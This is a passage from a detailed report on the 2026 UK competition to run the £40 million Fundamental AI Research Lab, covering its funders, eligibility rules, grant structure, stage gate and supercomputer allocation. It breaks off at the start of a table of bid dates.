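# The 2026 competition to run the UK's £40 million Fundamental AI Research Lab

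## The funding bodies and the decision to create a lab, up to February 2026

The Fundamental AI Research Lab is a British government scheme that pays universities to look for new ways of building artificial intelligence (AI). In March 2026 the government invited bids to run a single lab, with up to £40 million over six years. In June it chose two labs. University College London (UCL) leads SOFAIR, and the University of Oxford leads BOLD. They share up to £60 million. According to UKRI, the public funder behind the scheme, each lab started with about £8 million, and the rest depended on a second assessment after work had begun.

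### Who pays and who runs the competition

The money comes from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry that sets research and technology policy and divides the research budget among public agencies. The largest share goes to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which awards most government research grants. Times Higher Education reported in *UKRI's annual budget to hit nearly £10 billion by end of decade* that DSIT had £58.5 billion to allocate and gave UKRI nearly £39 billion of it over four years, starting with £9.2 billion in 2026-27.

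UKRI is made up of seven research councils and two other bodies, one of which, Innovate UK, supports companies. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which covers computer science and mathematics, ran the competition for the lab and awards the grants.

This division of labour was changing as the lab took shape. UKRI's *2026 budget allocations* (2026) describes a model in which councils still deliver many programmes, but a field that concerns several of them, such as AI, gets a single programme for the whole of UKRI. EPSRC (2025) recorded in its December 2025 Council minutes that the head of a research council would be responsible for each such programme, and that DSIT would pass more of its budget to UKRI to deliver the department's own priorities. Charlotte Deane, EPSRC's executive chair, took responsibility for the AI programme. So the lab is partly a DSIT project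 that EPSRC carries out, and partly an EPSRC investment in its own field.

UKRI calculates research grants from the full economic cost (FEC) of a project, which is everything the work costs a university, including staff time and a share of its building costs. EPSRC normally pays 80% of that. On a project with an FEC of £1 million, the university gets £800,000 and has to find the other £200,000 itself, so a sum quoted at FEC is larger than the amount EPSRC pays.

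Large grants may also have a stage gate, a second assessment partway through the work that the funder uses to decide whether to release the remaining money. A team that fails it can finish the work its first grant covers but gets no more money for the research.

Besides cash, the lab was to have time on the AI Research Resource (AIRR), the UK's publicly funded supercomputers for AI research, among them Isambard-AI in Bristol. The funders measure that time in GPU hours. One GPU hour is one hour's use of a single graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip on which developers train AI models.

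### What the funders mean by "fundamental"

The funders use "fundamental research" to mean work on the design of AI models, on how they learn, and on the theory that would explain why they succeed or fail. This is different from scaling, which means training bigger versions of a similar design on more data with more chips, and which is largely how AI companies have improved their models. It is also different from applying existing models, as hospitals, businesses and scientists do.

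UKRI's call for bids, *Fundamental AI Research Lab*, says the advances it seeks will "not simply emerge from scaling models". The UK government's press release launching the call, *Government to create new lab to keep UK in the fast lane*, names hallucinations (false statements a model presents as fact), unreliable memory and unpredictable reasoning as the faults ministers had in mind.

The call gives no evidence that larger models will continue to have these faults, but the case for the lab only partly depends on that prediction. EPSRC also wanted the lab to do research that commercial labs do not pursue because it is at too early a stage or too likely to fail. This is a familiar argument for public funding of science, and it could hold even if scaling continued to work well. Companies might be right to back the surest approach, but a country might still want someone to try the others.

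Some coverage called the project a frontier AI lab, including *UK Bets $50M on a Frontier AI Lab* (Bowling, 2026), a post on a small-business blog. The label is misleading because "frontier" usually refers to the most capable general-purpose models of the day and the companies that train them. The call uses the word in this sense, to describe the industrial labs whose main lines of work the new lab must not duplicate.

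The confusion is understandable, since other parts of government were using the word "frontier" more loosely. Innovate UK opened a "Frontier AI" competition for small firms in the same month. According to Royce's *New Innovate UK opportunities to build the UK's next wave*, that competition counted a system as frontier AI if it achieved world-leading scores on benchmarks or did something new in one specific area. A discovery from the Fundamental AI Research Lab might one day meet that definition, but the lab was never meant to build a British rival to the leading commercial models.

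### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

In July 2024 the science secretary asked Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur, to draw up a national plan for AI. Clifford also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a separate public body that funds high-risk research. The science secretary announced the plan to Parliament on 13 January 2025, in *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025).

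DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) has three parts, which cover foundations such as computing power, data and skills; the use of AI across public services and the economy; and "homegrown AI". In *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response*, the government committed to expanding the UK's public computing capacity at least twentyfold by 2030 and to beginning work on a new supercomputing facility that would double the AIRR's capacity.

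The plan's computing promises did the most for the future lab, because without this capacity a university team would have had few ways to test a new kind of model at scale. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026) reports that ministers had met 38 of the plan's 50 actions by 29 January 2026. Isambard-AI had opened in July 2025. The government had also set aside up to £250 million for extra AIRR capacity in the cloud, and it planned to increase the University of Cambridge's supercomputing capacity sixfold before the end of spring 2026.

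The progress report's discussion of homegrown AI is about companies. It ties Britain's stake in frontier AI to the Sovereign AI Unit, a part of DSIT with up to £500 million to invest in and support British AI firms. The report does not mention a lab for fundamental research, although EPSRC was already designing one that month. EPSRC's papers cite the Action Plan for the government's general ambitions, not for any action that called for a lab. The plan helped create the conditions for the lab, but the lab came more directly from UKRI's own strategy.

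### The UKRI AI strategy

By September 2025, EPSRC was reviewing what its portfolio in AI and other critical technologies should look like (EPSRC, 2025). At that month's Council meeting, members welcomed closer work with DSIT's technology teams on AI and computing. The review used three headings from the science minister, Patrick Vallance: curiosity-driven research, research on the government's priorities, and help for innovative companies to grow. In December the Council discussed a draft AI strategy for UKRI, and members raised the question of how much risk to accept and the need to move quickly as the technology changed. Neither meeting's published minutes mention a lab, though EPSRC withheld some passages from both.

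The strategy came out on 19 February 2026 as the *UKRI AI Research and Innovation Strategic Framework*. The UK government's accompanying press release, *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*, calls it UKRI's first AI strategy and commits £1.6 billion to it over four years, which made AI the largest single area of UKRI investment for 2026 to 2030. The figure includes work that UKRI carries out on DSIT's behalf, and the release warns that this part could change as plans are finalised. It excludes AI research that UKRI funds through its other programmes.

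Fundamental research has a place in the strategy, though not a dominant one. UKRI sets out six priority areas, and only the one called "technology development and future foundations" is mainly about creating new kinds of AI. The others concern AI as a tool for science, skills, adoption by business and public services, responsible use, and data and computing. Under the "foundations" heading UKRI undertakes to:

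- invest "at scale" in the mathematics, computer science and engineering beneath new AI systems, in areas where the UK is strong or could be
- maintain research capability in the core disciplines
- fund "critical mass investments", meaning grants large enough to bring many researchers together

The strategy names areas of strength including explainable AI (systems whose reasoning people can inspect), agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own), edge computing (running AI on local devices instead of in data centres) and models that use less energy. It also promises conditions in which "discovery-led, curiosity-driven research thrives".

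UKRI's reasons are mostly economic. It wants to use Britain's long tradition in mathematics and computer science to build a stronger domestic industry by 2031 and to attract frontier labs, multinational investment and private capital. The call for the lab repeats that last aim almost word for word. UKRI also argues that it should pay where markets fail to, and that it is the only public body that funds every stage from skills and infrastructure to finished technology. The press release adds that today's AI grew out of decades of curiosity-driven work in mathematics, computer science, neuroscience and linguistics.

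The strategy does not claim that current models are reaching their limits, an argument prominent in the March call. Nor does it name a lab or say how much of the £1.6 billion should go to fundamental work; it leaves the detail to a later delivery plan. Less than a fortnight after the strategy came out, DSIT nevertheless presented the lab as a first step in carrying it out.

According to the University of Cambridge's *UKRI Unveils Record £38.6 Billion Investment Plan with New 'Bucket' Funding Model*, AI was to receive over £1.5 billion from the parts of UKRI's budget reserved for strategic priorities and for innovation. If the lab draws on the same funds, as its place in the strategy suggests, ministers are paying for speculative science from a budget that has to produce economic results. That would help explain why the call for blue-sky research includes so many questions about industry,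 investment and routes to market.

### The AI research that UKRI already funded

UKRI already supported AI research hubs, which each link researchers at several universities around a theme. One of them, the Gen AI Hub, works on generative AI, meaning models that produce text and images. Its director, David Barber of UCL, went on to lead SOFAIR, as the hub announced in *David Barber to lead national research lab to make AI more accessible*. UKRI also paid for centres for doctoral training, which take in PhD students in yearly groups and teach them together.

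A third route is the Turing AI fellowships, which EPSRC runs to support individual researchers. In a later round, in November 2026, UKRI named 20 new fellows at a cost of more than £39 million, or about £2 million each. The total was almost as much as the government had first set aside for the whole lab. Three of the awards were meant to bring leading AI researchers to Britain. The other 17 went to specialists in other subjects who wanted to use AI, including a professor at the London School of Economics who will use it to study more than a million handwritten wills.

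The lab was to spend a similar sum on one research agenda under one director. EPSRC wanted a "critical mass" of researchers, with funding that was flexible and lasted long enough for them to change direction as the field changed. It also wanted the lab to strengthen ties between universities and to offer doctoral students something that UKRI's existing training grants did not.

On 18 March 2026, two weeks after the competition opened, UKRI's board heard that nobody had a complete view of UKRI's spending on AI. The board saw a need for more coherence, and its minutes list fragmented effort and a shortage of computing capacity among the major risks (UKRI, 2026). A large lab could reduce the fragmentation by drawing strong groups into one programme, but it would not ease the shortage because it would add to demand for the same machines.

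### Designing the competition, January and February 2026

The most detailed public record of the design work is the equality impact assessment that EPSRC's AI and robotics team completed for the lab. Public bodies in Britain use these assessments to consider how a decision might affect different groups of people. UKRI's *Equality Impact Assessment Form* dates the agreement on a stage gate to January 2026 and gives the reasons for it.

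EPSRC used a stage gate mainly because it wanted the grant to begin on 1 May 2026, which left too little time for the kind of application a £40 million programme would ordinarily require. The stage gate let it ask for less at the start. Assessors would first judge a team's vision and its ability to lead a large programme, and would examine partnerships and responsible research in more depth later, before most of the money was committed.

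In the same month, EPSRC scheduled the second decision for six months before the first research grant ran out. This would give researchers, many of whom universities hire on fixed-term contracts, at least six months' notice if the funding was about to stop. A PhD takes longer than the first research grant would last, so EPSRC gave doctoral students a separate six-year grant that would continue whatever the outcome of the stage gate.

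The team recorded two problems with the short timetable. Religious festivals fell within the six weeks that covered the opening, the deadline and the interviews, and applicants with children or other caring duties might struggle to take part. EPSRC lengthened the application window as far as the grant's 1 May start date allowed and planned to hold interviews by video. It then selected the option on the form to go ahead despite barriers it could not fully remove, citing "required strategic timescales". The form gives no reason for the start date.

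DSIT's confirmation of its funding came last. EPSRC waited for it before telling its "strategic framework" universities about the competition, which it did in the week before the call appeared. That timing suggests late February, but the form gives no exact date. Lisa Coles, EPSRC's head of AI and robotics, signed the assessment on 24 February. Part of the text must have been written after she signed, since it refers to the publication of the call in the past tense, but the change log is blank.

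## What the March 2026 call wanted and who could bid

EPSRC opened its call for bids on 2 March 2026, according to UKRI's *Fundamental AI Research Lab Intent to Apply* (2026), a short form that every lead organisation had to complete before bidding. On 4 March, DSIT issued a press release asking the country's AI experts for their "boldest and most ambitious proposals". Read on its own, the press release was misleading about what the lab could work on and who could apply to run it.

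### The press release and the call

In the press release, the UK government said the lab's research could tackle hallucinations, short memory and unpredictable reasoning. It linked this work to diagnosing illness earlier, making infrastructure more resilient and improving everyday tools for public services.

In the call, published on UKRI's funding website, EPSRC asked only that the lab focus on "novel fundamental AI development". It said it had set no research priorities because the range of possible research was wide and it wanted approaches that would meet future needs as well as present ones. It mentioned "structural limitations of current systems" but did not say what they were.

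Bidders could propose a new theory of how models learn even if it had no obvious bearing on hallucinations. A bid to make existing chatbots hallucinate less would have fitted the press release well, but it might have been out of scope for the call because AI companies work on the same problem.

Bidders could also take a hint from UKRI's AI strategy, which listed favoured fields such as edge computing and low-energy models. EPSRC said the lab would serve the strategy's goals but left the list out of the call. The winning proposals were closer to that list than to the faults named in the press release. According to the UK government's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper*, SOFAIR will develop open-source AI that runs on widely available hardware, and BOLD will look for more efficient ways for AI to learn. However, David Barber of SOFAIR also mentioned inaccurate answers as a weakness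 of current systems.

Both documents called for high-risk research. EPSRC also wanted a realistic plan for spending the money on a fixed timetable, with measures to prevent delays. These demands are compatible, because research can keep to a timetable even if the experiments fail, but they favoured teams with both unusual ideas and experienced administrators.

DSIT's press release left out the eligibility rules and did not mention that most of the money depended on a second assessment. Computer Weekly's *UK lab gets funding to drive foundational AI research* repeated the invitation to the country's AI experts, also without the rules. In the call, EPSRC warned that it expected strong competition for a single award and told organisations to apply only if they felt they fully met the criteria.

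### Research that companies were not doing

EPSRC's main test of scope was whether the research had the potential to "shape the trajectory of AI model development" and was in areas that commercial labs were not pursuing because the work was too early or too risky.

It is hard to find an idea that is likely to change how everyone builds models but that companies won't pursue. Companies have a strong reason to pursue an idea that looks that important, and one that they all reject may simply be poor. The best candidates were ideas whose possible benefits were large but too distant or uncertain for a business to wait for.

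It was also hard to show that companies were not already doing the work, because they do not publish everything. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that DeepMind had toughened its internal review of research papers and introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive ones about generative AI. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes a study that found the industry was withholding key information. A bidder who searched the published literature in March 2026 could easily have missed a project that a company had been running for a year.

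Elsewhere in the call, EPSRC used softer wording, saying that the lab must not duplicate "areas of emphasis" in industrial frontier labs. Public evidence can help show that a bid meets this condition, because products, job adverts and staff moves give some idea of a company's priorities, but it can also mislead. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that DeepMind had organised itself more tightly around Gemini, Google's main family of models. Nolan also reports figures from Zeki Data, a firm that tracks AI hiring, which show that language-model specialists made up a larger share of the people leaving DeepMind than of those joining it in the year to August 2026. Read alone, those figures might suggest that DeepMind was losing interest in language models.

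A bidder probably did better to explain why a company would leave the work alone. For instance, the approach might need years of theory before anyone could build a working model, or it might mean abandoning a design in which companies had already invested heavily. An assessor can judge such an argument without knowing what companies are doing internally. The leaders of the winning labs argued along these lines in June, after they had won, though their bids may have put the case differently. Jakob Foerster, who leads BOLD, said Britain could not win by trying to outspend the largest companies on data and computing power. Barber pointed out that current systems often have similar underlying designs.

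Any answer could also go out of date quickly. David Silver, who helped create DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaGo, left the company to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. According to Nolan, the start-up raised $1.1 billion in its first major funding round, many times the budget of the government's lab. A field that seemed too speculative for private investors in March might have attracted plenty of them by the end of the year. EPSRC expected the lab to adapt as the field changed, but did not explain in the call what should happen if a company took up the lab's main line of research.

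### The eligibility rules

EPSRC accepted bids only from organisations with what UKRI calls standard eligibility. UKRI's *Organisational eligibility* lists six types of body that can have it:

- universities and other higher education providers
- independent research organisations
- public sector research establishments
- UKRI's own institutes
- NHS bodies
- Catapults, which are centres that help industry develop new technology

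They can be privately owned, but they must be UK-based, UK-owned and not-for-profit. They must also show that they are financially viable, for example with three years of audited accounts. Charities and non-governmental organisations usually have only non-standard eligibility, which lets them apply for specific schemes, and the call for the lab was not one of them.

This rule did not require expertise in AI. In October 2026, UKRI's list of approved organisations included the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, but also the National Gallery and the Royal Shakespeare Company.

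Each bid also had to include an organisation with the power to award degrees. EPSRC did not give a reason, but it was probably that the lab had to train doctoral students.

EPSRC allowed each organisation to lead only one bid, but an organisation could also take part in others. Oxford and UCL each lead one of the winning labs and belong to the other. C2D3's *EPSRC Fundamental AI Research Lab call*, a notice from a data science centre at the University of Cambridge, told researchers there that each institution could make only one application and that the university's AI programme, ai@cam, would coordinate it.

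The limit on individuals was stricter. Each researcher could appear on only one bid, even as a junior member of the team. A sought-after specialist therefore had to choose between teams, and a university that took part in several bids needed different people for each.

EPSRC excluded anyone "solely based in an industrial establishment", which left room for academics who also worked for a company. UKRI's *Individual eligibility* (May 2026 version) allows applicants to have a part-time contract with an eligible organisation, or a substantial continuing relationship with one, such as an honorary post. If the same rules applied in March, a company scientist with a well-established honorary chair could have joined a bid.

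Researchers based abroad could be co-leads only under UKRI's agreements with the Research Council of Norway or with IIASA, an international research institute in Austria. This was slightly more generous than usual, since EPSRC's *Check if you're eligible for funding* lists the Norwegian agreement as the only standard route. Researchers who planned to move to the UK could be in a better position, because UKRI's residency rule covers people who intend to live there for the duration of the project.

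EPSRC gave conflicting instructions about everyone else. It told bidders to include other foreign collaborators, and British ones from organisations that UKRI had not approved, as "project partners". Further down the same page, it said it did not expect or permit project partners at this stage. Bidders could describe important partnerships in the text of the application, but a professor in Toronto or an engineer at a London company could not have a formal role. The winner would add partners later, for the second assessment.

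EPSRC also refused uninvited resubmissions of projects that had already gone to UKRI or any other funder. The call was open for only four weeks, and this rule stopped teams from saving time by reusing a proposal that had failed elsewhere.

### The changes of 5 and 13 March

In the first version of the call, EPSRC stated that an applicant "must be a university". It replaced "university" with "research organisation" on 5 March, the day after DSIT's press release, and made the same change in its instructions on interviews and tuition fees. The correction allowed an independent institute to lead a bid if a degree-awarding body joined it. The log of changes does not include a reason for the original wording.

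The second change, on 13 March, clarified the rules on partnerships. EPSRC had described the competition as open to "consortia", and the intent-to-submit survey asked lead organisations which partners they planned to work with. EPSRC now said these answers were for information only and not binding. It also welcomed bids from single institutions, because it expected the winner to keep expanding the lab after the award.

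The clarification came only on Friday 13 March, and the survey closed at 4pm the following Monday. An organisation that had ruled itself out because it lacked partners had one working day to reconsider. Cambridge's internal deadline for expressions of interest had already passed, on 11 March.

### What a lead organisation had to show

Beyond formal eligibility, EPSRC required lead organisations to demonstrate:

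- a considerable record of world-leading expertise in fundamental AI research
- an established research environment and the ability to set up and lead a large lab quickly
- a defined AI strategy
- an existing training environment that supports its students
- an ability to secure partnerships or resources from industry

EPSRC also looked for experience of setting up and running large, complex programmes, which made sense for a grant due to start a month after the bid deadline. But most of the list covers an organisation's past work, whereas the lab was meant to find ideas the field had neglected. A good record shows that a team can do excellent research and manage a budget, but it is weaker evidence that the team will pick the right unpopular idea. A newer group with a better idea would have struggled to qualify as the lead.

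### The lab that EPSRC had in mind

EPSRC suggested a structure for the lab but did not require it. The lab could be physical or virtual, and it could involve several institutions as long as one organisation led it. An academic with a strong record in fundamental AI would be the director. A training lead would be responsible for the doctoral students, and the wider leadership team would include people from different disciplines and career stages.

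A small management team would handle daily operations, with people in charge of technical work, finance, evaluation, and equality, diversity and inclusion. The equality, diversity and inclusion post had to be paid. EPSRC also required an independent advisory board.

The funders planned to stay closely involved. Until the second assessment, the lab would meet EPSRC and DSIT at least monthly. After that, EPSRC would have a place on the lab's leadership board, and the advisory board would meet every three months. The advisory board would be independent of the lab's managers, but its members would come from industry, universities and DSIT, the ministry that pays for the lab.

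The lab would have to send EPSRC updates every six months and a fuller report each year, and record its results on Researchfish, an online system for tracking what publicly funded research produces. EPSRC expected further reviews after about three and five years. In its first six months, the lab would work with EPSRC on a theory of change, a written account of how its activities should lead to the results it wants. That is a lot of reporting for research that may take years to produce anything, though it is fairly normal for a public grant of this size.

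EPSRC wanted the lab to make its data and code as open as possible and to help British industry use its discoveries. Over time the lab also had to attract substantial money or other support from outside, so that it could become sustainable by the end of the grant. Companies might pay for professorships, top up academic salaries or host researchers in their buildings.

These aims could conflict. A company has less reason to fund research that its competitors can download for free. It might still do so to get to know the researchers or to understand the results before its competitors do, but the more a frontier lab invests in a line of work, the harder it is to argue that companies are not pursuing it. EPSRC also required attention to research security, including possible concerns under the National Security and Investment Act, which allows ministers to intervene in deals that might threaten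 national security. Some results might therefore have to stay closed for security reasons rather than commercial ones.

EPSRC specified the doctoral training in more detail than the research. The lab would take at least ten students on four-year studentships, starting in 2026-27 or 2027-28. Each student needed a distinct and independent line of enquiry, and the lab's own objectives could not rely on the students' work, which fitted the decision to fund the students separately. EPSRC also required bidders to request funding for the equivalent of at least six full-time research associates, so that postdoctoral researchers would have time to help train the students.

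Up to half of the students could come from abroad. UKRI's equality impact assessment records that EPSRC had raised this limit from 30%. The lab could therefore recruit abroad much more freely than a bidding team could.

### Who could not bid in practice

Start-ups could not bid. UKRI does not usually fund businesses through its research councils, and a company run for profit fails the test for standard eligibility. A start-up's full-time staff could not be on the team, and the company could not be a project partner until the second assessment. At most, a university could describe an existing relationship with the company in its application. These rules excluded some of the people most likely to have tried an unconventional approach to building models.

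Start-ups could instead seek support from the UK Sovereign AI Fund, the state's venture fund for AI companies, which also offers up to one million GPU hours. But the fund invests in companies it expects to grow, on the same terms as private investors, so it suits a founder with a business plan better than a group that wants to spend six years on theory.

A small university could meet every formal rule, since it could award degrees, employ the researchers and lead its own bid. Supplying the evidence was harder, because a department with two or three outstanding AI researchers might have no experience of running a programme of this size, no university-wide AI strategy and few industrial partners.

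EPSRC's *Working with universities* names 36 strategic partners, which together hold about 95% of the council's funding. These are probably the "strategic framework" universities that heard about the competition a week before it opened. A university outside this group may therefore have started later than its rivals, and would have had two weeks to find out about the call, decide whether to lead and complete the survey.

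The more realistic choice was to join a larger university's bid. Yet all five universities the government named as members of the winning labs (UCL, Oxford, Cambridge, Edinburgh and Imperial College London) are among the 20 with the largest EPSRC portfolios. The competition therefore added to the funding of universities that already had the most. This does not prove that the rules were unfair, because these universities also have many of Britain's strongest AI groups.

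Whether an independent institute could bid depended on its legal status and its age. The Alan Turing Institute and the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences are both on UKRI's approved list. Neither could have led a bid under the original wording, but from 5 March either could have led one with a university alongside it. Both would still have had to show that they had a suitable environment for training doctoral students. In June the government mentioned the Turing only as an organisation that the new labs would work with.

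A newly founded non-profit AI lab was in a much weaker position. If it was a charity with non-standard eligibility, it could not lead a bid. It could apply to UKRI for approval as an independent research organisation, but would have to show that it could already lead research programmes and was financially sound, which is difficult without several years of accounts. Its researchers' best chance of joining a bid was to also hold a post at an eligible university.

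## The money and computing time on offer

The £40 million in the government's announcement was the most that EPSRC might pay over six years. It was divided into three grants, and winning the competition brought only two of them. UKRI's call set these upper limits:

| Grant | Planned dates | Full economic cost | EPSRC pays | University finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First research grant | May 2026 to October 2027 | £7.5 million | £6 million | £1.5 million |
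| Training grant | May 2026 to April 2032 | £1.9 million | £1.9 million | – |
| Second research grant | May 2027 to April 2032 | £40 million | £32 million | £8 million |
| Total | | £49.4 million | £39.9 million | £9.5 million |

The winner could therefore count on £7.9 million at the start, about a fifth of the total. The other £32 million depended on the stage gate. The 18-month and five-year research grants would overlap for six months in 2027, so that both fit into a six-year programme.

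EPSRC's call uses "£40 million" both for the total EPSRC might pay and for the full economic cost (FEC) of the second research grant alone. Mondaq's *UK government announces new AI research lab* gives the maximum award as £9.4 million, but that is the FEC of the first two grants, including £1.5 million that EPSRC would not pay.

### The university's 20%

Some of the university's £9.5 million would cover professors and buildings it already pays for, so not all of it would be new spending. But the university also has to find a fifth of the cost of the researchers it hires for the lab, and it will need more cash the faster the lab recruits.

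EPSRC asked for no matched funding beyond this 20%, and UKRI's rules barred assessors from considering a university's own contribution. Rich universities therefore could not improve their chances by offering extra money, though the 20% was no easier for poorer ones to afford.

### What the first research grant could buy

EPSRC's £6 million over 18 months comes to £4 million a year. The second grant would pay £6.4 million a year.

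Much of the first grant was likely to go on people. Every bid had to include at least six research associates, and bidders could also ask for software engineers, data scientists and research managers. The grant could also pay for travel, secondments and staff exchanges.

The grant could not pay for any piece of equipment worth more than £25,000, including VAT. A single server for training large models costs several times that, so the lab could not use the grant to build its own computing cluster. The rule makes sense for a grant that might end after 18 months, but it left the lab dependent on the AIRR for its larger experiments.

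### Ten doctoral students

For 2026-27, UKRI's *Guidance for training grant holders* sets a minimum stipend (the student's living allowance) of £21,805 and a fee of £5,238, a total of £27,043 a year. Ten students for four years would cost about £1.08 million, leaving roughly £820,000 of the training grant.

Up to £350,000 of that could go on managing the doctoral programme. The remaining £470,000 or so, nearly £12,000 per student per year, could cover travel, consumables, access to facilities and specialist courses such as summer schools. The lab could also use it to pay higher stipends, if it could justify them, or to take more students. An extra student at the minimum rates costs about £108,000 over four years, so the money would pay for four more, leaving little for travel.

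Higher stipends might well be the better use of the money. AI companies recruit from the same small group of people, and a £21,805 stipend is not much to offer someone who could work for one. EPSRC also allowed businesses to top up the stipends.

Inflation should not affect these sums much. The minimum stipend has risen by about 40% since 2021-22, when it was £15,609, but EPSRC told bidders to use 2026-27 rates throughout and said UKRI would add an allowance for later increases.

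The university would still have to cover some training costs, although EPSRC described the training grant as paid in full. Supervisors could not charge their time to the grant, and the university could not charge UKRI more for an overseas student than for a British one. The lab also could not move money between the research and training grants to cover a shortage in either.

### Two million GPU hours a year

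EPSRC also offered 2 million GPU hours a year on the AIRR, equivalent to about 228 GPUs running continuously. The first research grant came with 3 million hours over 18 months, which is the same rate.

Isambard-AI, the largest machine in the AIRR, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*. Each chip combines a GPU with an ordinary processor. The lab's share is equivalent to about 4% of the machine, or all of it for 15 days a year. The AIRR also includes Dawn, a Cambridge machine with 1,024 Intel GPUs, and the call did not specify which computer the lab would use.

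The lab's computing time was generous by the standards of British public research. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* lists three ordinary ways to apply for time, and the largest award through any of them was 150,000 GPU hours over six months. The lab would have about 1 million GPU hours in the same period. Later in 2026 the government ran a bigger competition, described in its *AI open access call*, which offered 8 million GPU hours in total and at most 1.4 million to any one project.

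In March, the UK government valued the lab's computing time at "tens of millions of pounds", which is plausible. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a European language model, assumes a price of €2 per GPU hour on an older Nvidia chip. At that price, 12 million hours over six years would cost €24 million (roughly £20 million), and time on newer chips would probably cost more, so the computing time could be worth at least half as much as the cash. When the government announced two labs in June, it again promised computing worth tens of millions of pounds but did not say how many hours each lab would get.

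### What size of model this could train

The closest comparison is Apertus, a language model that Swiss public institutions trained on the same type of chip. Its largest version has 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports that training it took about three months and more than 6 million GPU hours, on up to 4,096 GPUs at once. That many GPU hours would use up three years of the lab's share.

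Some designs need less computing time to train. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives 2.1 million hours for the larger of two models, which is about one year's share. This model has more parameters than Apertus but uses only a small fraction of them for each word it processes. The smaller model needed a little over a tenth as many hours.

The share is enough for many early tests. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports that training a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) took 790 hours on GH200 chips. The lab could do that about 2,500 times a year. A model with 3 billion parameters, trained on five times as much text, took 6,300 hours, and the lab could train more than 300 of those a year.

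These figures cover only the training runs, and a whole project needs much more computing time. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes the Apertus team's later update to its models, reports about 2 million GPU hours for the main training runs and an allocation of 9 million for the whole project. A lab that planned to use a full year's share to train one large model would have nothing left for the experiments needed to develop it.

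### When the government needs the machines

EPSRC called the 2 million hours a "guarantee" in one part of the call and "up to 2 million" in another. The second wording is safer to rely on, because the government kept the right to put other work first, such as responding to a national crisis or "enabling large-scale research for public benefit". If this disrupted the lab's plans, the lab would get advance notice and help to reschedule.

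The first example is hard to object to, but the second is much broader because it could cover another team's research project. EPSRC did not limit how long a delay could last or say how much notice it would give.

Other schemes have similar terms. UKRI's *Turing AI Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships EOI for AI Research Resource* has almost the same clause for individual researchers, and the government's open access competition lets its funders, UKRI and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, pause any project for urgent national needs. Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives 'digital' back to DCMS* (2026) reported in July that the new department was formed by merging DSIT with the business department.

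A pause need not destroy any work. Coles and colleagues describe how the Apertus team saved the model's state shortly before each block of computing time ran out and resumed from there in the next. The lab could do the same, but it would still lose time. It had to apply for the second research grant about six months after starting, so a month's delay before then would use up about a sixth of the time it had to produce results.

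Competition for the machines was strong even without a crisis. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that start-ups asked for more than 67 million GPU hours in three months. Isambard-AI could not supply that many in a year, even if every processor ran constantly. The government responded by doubling the start-ups' share of the AIRR. Its planned expansion of the AIRR should ease the pressure, and newer chips would also do more work per hour.

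### Is it enough?

Capacity's *UK launches £40m 'Moonshot' AI lab to challenge the US and China* (2026) objected on the day of the launch that the money and computing time are tiny beside what companies spend, pointing to the vast private capital and computing power behind American AI labs.

Bowling puts Google's spending on AI infrastructure in 2026 at $175 billion to $185 billion. At that rate, Google would spend the lab's six-year budget of £40 million in under three hours. Bowling's blog is not the best source for this figure, but even if it is ten times too high, Google would spend the lab's budget in little more than a day.

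The gap in computing power is also very large. Coles and colleagues note that companies and governments have announced data centres with around 100,000 GPUs. One of these could supply the lab's yearly share of computing time in 20 hours.

The gap between the lab and a large AI company is more in speed and the number of attempts than in the size of any one training run. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) cites Meta's figure of 7.38 million GPU hours for the main training of two models, which the lab's share would cover in less than four years. A data centre with 100,000 GPUs could in principle do the same work in about three days, so the company could try again the following week if the result was disappointing.

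In its March press release, the UK government said the lab would rethink how developers build AI "rather than simply scaling up existing systems". Jakob Foerster of BOLD made a similar case in June, arguing that a mathematician working on a theory of how models learn may need hardly any computing power, and that the lab could test hundreds of new training methods a year on small models.

This is a good answer for early research. It is less convincing once the lab has found something that works, because an advantage on a small model may shrink or disappear on a large one. To persuade companies to abandon their current designs, researchers usually have to train the new design and a conventional one at several sizes and show that the advantage remains as the models grow.

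A single research project could use more than half of the lab's yearly share of computing time. *Panoptic Scene Program Diffusion Transformer* (2026) describes a new design for an image-generating model and tests it at sizes from 0.5 billion to 3 billion parameters. The project used about 1.1 million GPU hours on chips of the same generation as Isambard-AI's. About a third of those hours went on work outside the main paper's experiments. The lab could run one or two projects like this a year, and even then it would only have shown that an idea worked on fairly small models.

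The lab could save some time by comparing its results with existing models. Apertus is useful here because its developers published their training code and details of their data. But the lab would still have to train its own design, and unusual designs bring engineering problems. Coles and colleagues report that one non-standard component of Apertus stopped the training software from working with some versions of its supporting software, and engineers at the Swiss supercomputing centre had to write special code to fix it. A design that departed further from the usual one would probably need more of this work, so the lab's money for software engineers could matter as much as its GPU hours.

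Over six years, the lab could explore many ideas, test several of them properly at small and medium sizes, and perhaps train one model on the scale of Apertus. That may be enough for research on AI that runs on ordinary hardware, since showing that a small model works well doesn't require a huge one. To test an idea meant to improve the most capable models, the lab would probably need more computing power, which BOLD was already seeking in the second half of 2026, or a company willing to run the decisive test on its own machines.

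## Preparing a bid in March 2026

Bidders had 29 days to turn an idea for the lab into an application, and had to decide within the first 14 whether to enter at all. EPSRC planned these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 2 March | Call opens | – |
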